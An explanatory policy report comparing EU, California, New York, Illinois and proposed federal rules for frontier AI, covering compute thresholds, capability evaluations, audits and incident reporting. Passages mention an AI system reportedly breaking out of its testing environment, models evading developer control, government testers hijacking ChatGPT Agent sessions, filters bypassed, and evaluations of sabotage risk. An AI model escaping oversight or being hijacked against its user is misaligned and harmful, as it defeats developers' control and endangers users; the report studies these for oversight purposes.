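# Who does what in a frontier AI regime: defining frontier AI, evaluating catastrophic risk, verifying developers' claims and receiving incident reports

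## What jobs does a frontier AI regime have to do, and who does them now?

A frontier AI regime is a body of rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. It is meant to reduce the chance that such a model contributes to a disaster, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by attacking computer systems without human supervision. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California passed a narrower law in 2025. New York and Illinois have laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. Congress has passed nothing comparable, although a bill, the FRONTIER Act, has been before the House of Representatives since July 2026.

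These laws use the same basic terms. Foundation models are AI models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, and frontier models are the most capable of them at a given time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models of March 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so a statute that listed them by name would already be out of date. Legislators mostly use the amount of computation that went into training as a measurable proxy for capability. A model above a fixed compute threshold counts as a frontier model, and a frontier developer is a company or other body that has trained one or begun to. California's law puts some duties on every frontier developer and others only on "large" ones, according to a summary on JD Supra.

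Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A thief who copies the weights has the model without the filters and monitoring that its developer runs around it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and finds that nearly all include security measures such as protecting weights.

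"Catastrophic risk" has a narrower meaning in American law than in ordinary speech. In Counsel Stack's copy of the California statute, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has the same figures and ties them to a single incident of one of three types:

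- The model gives help that is not publicly available towards a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes job losses and the slow spread of false information, however large they become. The EU uses the term "systemic risk", and its list of such risks includes harmful manipulation.

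A safety framework is a developer's written rules for assessing and reducing such risks. California requires large frontier developers to publish one (the statute calls it a "frontier AI framework") and follow it. Violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million each, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Internal use means a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. A model can write code and operate company systems for months before any customer sees it, so California also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use, normally every three months.

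### Six jobs and one model

Put in the order in which information flows, the jobs are these:

1. Define which models and developers the rules cover. Legislatures do this by statute. In the EU, regulators can also designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk.
2. Evaluate what each model can do. Developers run most of the tests, outside evaluators run some, and government institutes test by agreement.
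3. Judge whether the developer's safety framework is good enough. The EU's AI Office can do this. California's law gives the task to nobody outside the company.
4. Check that the developer follows its framework. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028. In California the check comes mainly from employees who report breaches and from the state attorney general.
5. Receive reports when something goes wrong. California's emergency services office and the EU's AI Office do this now.
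6. Act on what the other five jobs turn up, by means of a penalty, a court order or a restriction on the model.

Tarn, an invented company, trains and releases one model, Tarn-5. The training run crosses the compute threshold and Tarn's revenue makes it a large developer, so it has to publish a framework. Before release, Tarn's staff test whether the model gives people without laboratory training real help towards making a dangerous virus. They find that it does, and so does an outside evaluator. Tarn's framework allows it to sell a model with that ability only with filters that block such requests. Testers get past the filters in an afternoon, so somebody has to judge whether filters are enough, and Tarn adds identity checks for users who ask about virology. Six months later, an auditor discovers that engineers had switched the filters off for one business customer. In the same month, an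 intruder copies the model's weights. Tarn reports the theft to the state, and an official has to decide whether to seek a penalty, warn other developers or try to restrict what Tarn does next.

A mistake early in this sequence undermines the later steps. If the evaluators had missed the virology result, the rule about filters would never have applied to Tarn-5. An auditor would have found Tarn in full compliance, and the government would have first learned of trouble from an incident report. Information from later steps also has to reach the people responsible for earlier ones. The theft is evidence that Tarn's security rules were too weak, but only someone with authority over the framework can act on it.

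### Three checks that people confuse

A capability evaluation, such as the virology test on Tarn-5, measures what a model can do. An adequacy assessment is a judgement on whether the developer's framework and safeguards are sufficient, given those capabilities. A compliance audit checks whether the developer follows its own rules. Tarn could pass a compliance audit by following a worthless framework, or fail one by ignoring an excellent framework.

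Even careful writers confuse evaluating a model with auditing a developer's compliance. CSIS lists Illinois among the states that require "third-party model evaluations", but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the requirement as an annual compliance audit. An auditor could in principle complete that audit without testing a model.

The FRONTIER Act has separate provisions for the audit and the assessment. A large developer would hire a third party each year to report whether it had "substantially complied" with its framework. A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private verifier licensed by the government, to assess adequacy. The bill's standard for adequacy is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder to judge than compliance.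 An auditor could use records and interviews to help establish whether Tarn ran its filters, but an IVO would have to weigh the probability of events that have never happened. The two jobs would still overlap, because the developer's filing to the government after each IVO assessment would also have to include the IVO's finding on whether the developer had conformed to its framework.

### The actors

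Developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, currently do most of the work. They write the frameworks, run most of the evaluations and are usually the first to know when something has gone wrong. They can also hire or invite in private outside evaluators and auditors. The EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories to using independent external evaluators for new models, unless they are similarly safe to, or safer than, earlier ones.

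Several governments, including those of the United States and Britain, have specialist bodies that test AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the US Commerce Department, was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it. CSIS reports that by June 2026 it had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. These agreements are voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests models for the British government.

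The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, receives reports of serious incidents and runs an online channel for whistleblowers. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and developers' summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. State and federal attorneys general take developers to court. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the new law. California law also protects a developer's employees from retaliation if they take evidence of danger to the state's attorney general or certain other authorities.

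### "Trust but verify"

Almost all the evidence about a frontier model's dangers starts out inside the company that built it, which holds the test results, usage logs and records of near misses. When Representative Erin Houchin and her co-sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, she said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

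In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. He then asked the scholars Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a study of what the state should do instead. Bommasani and colleagues published the resulting report in June 2025. They took no position on any particular bill. They found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, including how developers acquire data, how they test models before release and what effects the models have afterwards. They also judged the science of AI evaluation immature, which left lawmakers a poor basis for detailed technical rules.

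Their answer was "trust but verify". Developers, who have the expertise, would work out how to manage risk and publish what they do, to standards that policymakers set. To verify developers' claims, they proposed sources of information that a developer does not fully control: outside evaluators with legal protection for their research, employees who can speak up safely, and a system for reporting harm after release. They drew on the history of consumer products and the energy industry, where they saw gains from using industry knowledge and checking safety claims independently.

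*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, restates the case as an "evidence dilemma". Legislating early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. On this view, SB 53, the California law that followed the report, is partly a way to produce the evidence that later laws will need.

California so far relies more on trusting developers' claims than on verifying them. According to CSIS, legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require developers to retain a third-party evaluator, but removed the requirement before final passage. Developers now need only disclose whether they used one. The state otherwise relies on incident reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general, and the first two depend on people inside the company. Ziosi accepts that California will have to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment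 ecosystem".

A second weakness is that developers have a reason to promise little if the law penalises them for breaking their own promises. New York's law partly addresses this by requiring more detailed frameworks, and the FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for them.

### The laws and the bill in December 2026

| Law or bill | Status | Key dates |
|---|---|---|
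| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force | Act adopted 2024; Code expected of signatories from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force | Signed September 2025; effective January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, Responsible AI Safety and Education Act | Signed, not yet in effect | Signed December 2025; effective January 1, 2027 |
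| Illinois SB 315, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed, not yet in effect | Signed July 6, 2026; effective January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Bill before the House | Introduced July 23, 2026; summary of a revised version published November 19, 2026 |

The EU's AI Act binds any company that deploys a sufficiently large model in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how a developer can meet the Act's duties. Meta declined to sign the Code. Kodama and Chen explain that a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and may face more requests for information.

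The California, New York and Illinois laws closely resemble one another. The New York State Senate's text of RAISE opens its definition of catastrophic risk with the same words as California's, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the Illinois act as largely modelled on the other two. Lawyers still disagree about the laws' combined effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as elsewhere. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) see an "emerging patchwork" and note that Illinois acted against strong opposition from the Trump administration.

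The first description fits better for the core duties, but the laws differ in reach and procedure. RAISE applies to models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York (DLA Piper, 2026), while the California and Illinois laws set no minimum level of in-state activity. Illinois will also bar a covered developer from operating a frontier model there unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The largest difference is Illinois's audit duty, which will not apply during the law's first year.

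The FRONTIER Act would move most of the six jobs to the federal government. Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts introduced it with two co-sponsors from each party. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license IVOs. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to her press release, carried by Targeted News Service.

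The bill could also affect how long the state laws matter. The July summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), describes a clause that would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

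## Who decides which models and developers count as frontier?

The invented company Tarn had to have a safety framework only because of its compute and revenue. If these had been lower, it would have had far fewer obligations, even if its model gave the same help with a virus. The thresholds therefore determine which companies face any of the later checks.

"Frontier" can refer to models at or beyond the cutting edge or to models above some level of risk, and the two meanings call for different measures. Toner and Fist, two policy analysts who summarised a series of expert workshops early in the debate, drew this distinction. The two groups of models are largely the same when a law is new, but they diverge later because a model that can help with a weapon today will still be able to do so in five years, when it is far behind the best models. Toner and Fist favoured the cutting-edge definition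 because they wanted regulation to improve governments' understanding of where the most advanced models were heading.

### Four ways to draw the line

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a given type of model it correlates strongly with capability, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. When Toner and Fist wrote, the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold automatically exempted small companies. A compute threshold misses models that become dangerous with little compute. It can also miss narrow models, such as advanced successors to the protein-folding model AlphaFold. Developers can use their own records to check whether a model crosses the threshold, but outsiders have to rely on those records or on estimates.

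Revenue and spending are measures of the company. Revenue is the easiest figure to check, at least where a company publishes accounts, and it gives some idea of who can pay for compliance. But a revenue threshold misses a well-funded laboratory that has yet to sell anything. A threshold based on AI development spending can include it, but somebody has to decide which salaries, chips and data centres count. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill applies to a developer that has spent at least $100 million over the past year and has put at least $5 million into one model.

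Measured capability is the criterion closest to the danger the laws are meant to prevent, and it could catch a small model that gave real help with a weapon. Applying it takes expertise and access to the model, and the results come only after much of the training is over. A more serious objection, from Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, is that a company has a reason not to test for dangerous capabilities if finding them would bring it under regulation. Tarn could have stayed outside such a law by never running its virology test. Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider a capability trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities, but only with caution, because experts still disagree about what would count as evidence.

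Frontier status can also be defined by a model's distance from the state of the art, which depends on what rivals have built. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar 12-month rule. This threshold moves without new legislation, and anyone with the test scores can apply it. However, a developer can't know before training how capable its rivals' models will be, and a model that drops out of scope after a year is no safer than it was. Brundage and colleagues add that a slowdown in progress would leave very few systems covered. They accept that inputs such as compute and revenue are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why regulators use them.

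### The tests in the laws and the federal bill

The EU's test is formally about capability. Article 51 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" and presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

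The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. An annex to the Act lists the factors it must consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Commission can therefore cover a dangerous model that took little compute to train without changing the threshold for other models.

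The American tests are more mechanical. California's SB 53 has one compute threshold and one revenue threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, has three tiers.

| Rule | Training compute | Money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model with systemic risk | Over 10^25 (presumption), or designation by the Commission | None |
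| SB 53, frontier developer | Over 10^26 | None |
| SB 53, large frontier developer | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | Over 10^26 | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large frontier developer | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large frontier developer | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months |

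Under both American texts, a developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, so a laboratory inside a large technology group counts the group's revenue as well as its own.

A common approximation shows how the compute thresholds work. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the model's adjustable weights and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Suppose that Tarn's previous model, Tarn-4, had 400 billion parameters and learned from 30 trillion tokens:

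6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

That is about seven times the EU threshold but 28% below the American one. If Tarn stopped there, the model would fall under the EU's rules if Tarn offered it in Europe, but not under either set of American rules. Suppose Tarn then uses another 4 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and strengthens successful behaviour, bringing the total to 1.12 × 10^26. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count this later training, so Tarn becomes a frontier developer under each.

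California's rule could apply earlier because its definition includes computing power that a developer "intends to use". If Tarn already planned the second run, it would qualify as soon as it began the first. The federal definition of a frontier developer lacks those words.

A laboratory that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations but has no revenue would be in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier whether it had spent $2 billion or $20 billion on AI in the past three years, because both higher tiers require revenue as well as spending. In California it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. Developers in the lowest federal tier must publish a report when they deploy a model and must report critical safety incidents. A laboratory with nothing on the market may have deployed nothing, in which case only the duty to report incidents would apply.

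The same laboratory would become a large developer under the federal bill within weeks if its revenue reached $60 million, because the figures are recalculated on the first day of each month. Under SB 53, a company whose revenue passed $500 million in February would not become a large developer until the following January.

The revenue requirement is hard to justify as a measure of risk. It may be meant to spare companies that can't afford an audit, but a laboratory that has spent $2 billion can afford one. At the middle tier the requirement would exempt few developers, since $50 million in revenue is a small sum for a company selling a frontier model. It matters more at the top tier, where a developer with $4 billion in revenue and $15 billion in spending would avoid the adequacy assessment that the bill reserves for very large developers.

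### Developers classify themselves

Each developer makes the initial decision itself, adding up its own compute, revenue and spending to determine which rules apply. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would file a disclosure statement with the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would publish a list of these developers. A large developer that developed or operated a frontier model without a current statement would have to pay $10,000 a day. Developers in the lowest tier would not have to file, so the laboratory with no revenue would not appear on the list.

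Outsiders can't easily check the compute figure, because companies often keep the size of their models secret. To judge whether OpenAI's o1-mini would have crossed the 10^26 threshold, Ball and Ramakrishnan relied on a Microsoft research paper that suggested the model had 100 billion parameters. They warned that Microsoft might have released the figure by accident and that it might be wrong.

Even an honest developer would have to decide which computing to count. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy. If a final run took 9.5 × 10^25 operations and the developer had to repeat 1 × 10^25 of them after a crash, the model exceeds the American threshold only if the repeated operations count. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same problem for failed experiments, models that keep learning after release, and synthetic data (training material written by another model). A recital to the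 AI Act counts the computing used to generate synthetic data, but SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't mention it.

Toner and Fist expected developers to use such ambiguities to stay under the line. They compared compute thresholds to the American rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large transactions into smaller ones. They suggested light duties on companies that rent out computing power, such as checking the identity and plans of very large customers. This could help a regulator find developers that should have come forward, although it would work less well for developers that own their data centres.

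### How capable models can stay under the line

Training gets more efficient every year. Reason Foundation cites a historical pattern in which algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, training a model to a level of ability that requires 10^26 operations today would require an eighth as many, 1.25 × 10^25, in four years. The American laws would then miss new models as capable as those they cover now, but still cover older, less efficient ones.

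Distillation makes the gap larger. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so the student gains some of the teacher's ability without repeating its training. Suppose a student with 30 billion parameters is trained on 5 trillion tokens generated by Tarn-4. Training the student takes about 9 × 10^23 operations, and generating the tokens takes about 4 × 10^24, at two operations per teacher parameter for each token. The total is less than half the EU threshold. A compute rule would cover the student only if it also counted the teacher's own training.

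An earlier version of New York's RAISE bill used a cost threshold to address this problem. According to Reason Foundation, it covered some smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build. The legislature aimed that provision at models distilled from frontier ones. A distilled model is usually less capable than the model it was distilled from, so distillation weakens a compute threshold more as a test of danger than as a test of who is at the cutting edge.

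Another difficulty is that none of the thresholds in the table counts inference computing, which is used to run a finished model. Many current models perform better when they have more computing power to work through a problem before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI released o1, which worked in this way, shortly after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill's drafters had expected progress to come from ever larger training runs. A smaller version of o1, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together on one task.

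Part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism applies less to the later texts. In mid-2025, they reported industry estimates that training after the initial run made up 10 to 20% of total training compute, up from about 1% when lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act account for this by counting reinforcement learning and other later training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold set now.

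Compute therefore remains a reasonable way to identify the companies at the cutting edge, but it is a poor way, and getting worse, to identify every model that could help with a weapon. This matters even for companies the laws already cover, because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require a safety framework only for a developer's frontier models. Tarn could leave a capable small model out of its framework if the model used too little compute to count as frontier.

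### Who can move the line

California leaves the decision to its legislature. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether a developer could know its status before training, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders could verify the result. It must also follow any federal definition that fits the state law's purposes.

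An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state attorney general adjust the definition by regulation. The legislature removed that power and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists both among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The committee's earlier analysis of *SB 1047* describes a proposal to let a new Frontier Model Division update the definition starting in 2027.

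In the EU, the Commission can amend the compute threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament and the member states can block. The scientific panel can prompt the Commission to look at a particular model but can't designate one itself. The FRONTIER Act also provides for expert panels, but they advise on licences for private verifiers.

Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary could raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule was published.

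The bill doesn't explain why the threshold can be raised but not lowered, but there is a reasonable case for this rule. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed threshold, including some far behind the leaders. Critics of SB 1047 made this complaint, and its sponsors responded by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million. Raising the threshold also frees companies from duties, while lowering it would impose duties and penalties on companies that Congress had chosen to leave out. The federal bill's sponsors wanted a limited law. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes the rulemaking power as "narrow", and co-sponsor Scott Franklin told Ripon Advance, in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies".

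The Under Secretary can't lower a threshold, even when the bill's own criteria call for it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest. The official must also take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers reach the same ability with less computing and so are an argument for a lower threshold. If a dangerous model appeared at 5 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary could apply these criteria and conclude that the threshold was too high, but Congress would have to pass another law to lower it. It is unclear from the text whether the official could even reverse an earlier increase that proved to be a mistake.

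California instead instructs its Department of Technology to keep the definition fitted to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which would tend to raise the threshold as the leading models advance. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that additional legislation might then be needed.

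A power to raise or lower the threshold, with the same notice period and published reasons, would suit the federal criteria better. Another option is the EU's power to designate individual models, which is less disruptive because it can cover a dangerous model without covering every harmless model of the same size. But it gives officials more discretion, and a developer can't be certain in advance that its model won't be designated.

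### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the main target of regulation. Their sample rule covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The laboratory with no revenue would qualify if it had spent its $2 billion in a single year, but not if it had spread the money evenly over three.

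Their argument starts from dangers that a rule about each model's properties would miss, because they don't belong to any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal the design of a powerful training method, or hire someone who sabotages its internal systems. It might also have one model that acts skilfully on its own but knows little about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. The danger could come from using the two together.

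They compare AI companies with banks. American law regulates many financial institutions according to their size and other characteristics, partly because financial products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug manufacturer, by contrast, rarely does anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Frontier models keep changing after release and need continuous monitoring, so on this view they are more like financial products than drugs.

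Regulating the company also avoids disputes over what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend existing models, so a rule that applies at each release has to separate major changes from minor ones. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in the systems it runs.

One objection is that companies could divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice among so few firms. Treating related companies as one depends on careful drafting, however. SB 53 counts companies under direct or indirect control as affiliates, but the FRONTIER Act's definition mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it could exclude a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. This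 looks like a drafting error, but it would matter to a company close to a threshold.

Spending can also be hard to measure. The federal bill counts money "attributable to" AI development, training, security and evaluation, however the company treats it in its accounts. A data centre may train models at night and serve customers during the day, so someone would have to divide its cost between the two uses. Auditors could probably settle disputes about that division more easily than disputes about failed training runs, because businesses routinely allocate shared costs.

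The more serious reply is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below any spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still need special oversight even then, and support heavy investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They add that strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination.

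The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches, using compute to decide which companies are covered and a company's finances to decide how extensive its duties are. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a mixture a sensible intermediate step if the duties extend to the company's wider activities. Some of the bill's duties do extend that far, since the private verifier would also examine a very large developer's governance and its internal use of frontier models. But a company that spent $20 billion on hundreds of smaller models would not be covered if none of them used more than 10^26 operations.

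## Who tests whether a model could cause a catastrophe?

Compute thresholds identify which models deserve attention, but they don't show whether a particular model can help a novice make a virus or break into a power company's network. Answering that question takes a capability evaluation, and no federal statute requires a developer to let outsiders run one before release.

### One evaluation from start to finish

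An evaluation starts with a threat model, which sets out who might cause the harm, by what steps, and where an AI system would help. Tarn's staff chose a person with no laboratory training who wants to make a dangerous virus. They could instead have chosen a team of trained biologists stuck on one difficult step, and a model might be very useful to the team but useless to the novice. A developer that makes this choice alone may pick the threat it already knows how to measure. Brundage and colleagues found that neither companies nor evaluators typically publish substantive threat models, so outsiders seldom learn when this happens. Intelligence agencies may know which groups have tried to make such weapons and where they failed, which a company can't easily learn.

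Testers can't responsibly ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so they have to use a substitute. Written questions about laboratory problems are quick and inexpensive, but a model may have seen them in its training data. A model that answers them well may still be little help to a novice whose cell cultures keep dying. Tarn instead runs a controlled trial with a harmless virus. It randomly assigns untrained volunteers to use the internet with or without Tarn-5, then compares how many in each group finish the laboratory work. Evaluators call the difference between the groups the model's uplift. A developer can weaken such a trial without falsifying anything, for example by giving volunteers a week when a determined attacker would have a year.

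Evaluators then have to draw out everything the model can do, a step they call elicitation. The version that customers use refuses many questions about viruses, so testing it partly measures its refusals. A thief with the model's weights could train the refusals away. A good test therefore uses a version without safeguards, gives it suitable tools and allows repeated attempts. If a model completes a hacking task in 5% of independent attempts, an attacker who can try 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50). A test with one attempt per task would record 5%. Developers have the best access for elicitation but little commercial reason to do it thoroughly, since a more alarming result may delay the release.

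The pass mark should be set before the results arrive, or people under pressure to release the model can adjust it to fit. American statutes define catastrophic risk in deaths and dollars of damage, and there is no agreed way to convert those into a test score. Tarn chose its own figure, and its framework requires extra safeguards if the model raises novices' success rate by 15 percentage points or more.

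Suppose that 12 of the 30 volunteers with Tarn-5 finish the work, against 6 of the 30 without it. The uplift is 20 points, which is over the mark, but with so few volunteers the 95% confidence interval is very wide:

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/30 + 0.2 × 0.8/30) = 0.20 ± 0.23

The true uplift could be from slightly below zero to 43 points. A developer in a hurry could truthfully announce that it had found no statistically significant effect. Tarn repeats the trial with 120 volunteers in each group and gets the same success rates, which narrows the range to between 9 and 31 points. The model clearly helps, but the lower end is still under Tarn's pass mark, so somebody has to decide whether a model passes when the result is uncertain. If Tarn had kept the trial private, it could have stopped after the first round. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company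 has softened or withheld negative findings.

Tarn's executives then decide whether to release the model, perhaps with investors waiting and a rival about to launch. An outside evaluator can give them a second opinion, but in the United States no evaluator can overrule them.

### What each kind of evaluator can do

Developers can test partly trained versions, inspect the model's weights and read the reasoning it produces before it answers. They can also begin months before anyone else. Outside testers are useful mainly because they have less at stake in the result, and sometimes because they know things the developer doesn't.

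Government institutes are the testers most likely to have special knowledge. A test of nuclear weapons expertise may need an answer key that most company staff aren't allowed to see. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes testing in classified environments, with evaluators from across the government taking part. Developers often give the evaluators models with reduced or removed safeguards, which solves much of the problem of getting a model to show what it can do.

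Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most private evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary users. A few got earlier or deeper access, generally under confidential contracts that let the developer influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 shows what a private evaluator can do with better terms. OpenAI gave METR access four weeks before release and let it see the model's reasoning. METR estimated that GPT-5 could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. It concluded that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by automating AI research, sabotaging its developer or operating beyond human control. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

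Government testers have found faults that developers missed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's staff combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the AI, and could then take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with access to versions of the models that don't refuse requests and to the safety monitors' reasoning. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

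Developers have also begun to test one another's models. In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's released models with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 readily helped with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons. A rival has the skill for this work and no reason to be lenient, but it has its own commercial interest. Neither company is likely to let the other test an unreleased model.

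Later that year METR reviewed evidence that Anthropic had already gathered, without running new tests. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of its models sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed but criticised parts of the argument. Such a review takes far less time than a fresh evaluation, but the reviewer depends on the developer for most of the facts. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

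They would give most of the outside work to private bodies under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that a private system avoids concentrating oversight in one institution. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), Khan (2026) questions the need for a private system. She thinks certified private assessors make sense when there are too many assessments for officials to do, but she counts only about five frontier developers. She argues that government staff could start sooner, would stay close to the classified data and wouldn't be paid by the company they were testing. She accepts that a mixture of government and private assessors could become reasonable as models and internal deployments multiply.

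Khan's argument is persuasive for biological, nuclear and cyber tests that require secret information. But it depends on a government institute having enough staff and some independence from politics, and the American one currently has neither.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

CAISI's first voluntary agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is about two a month if the count begins with the first agreements. NIST's announcement has no information on how long or thorough the evaluations were.

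The centre has since lost much of its standing. According to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, which is one of the few ways a tester that can't compel anyone can put pressure on a developer.

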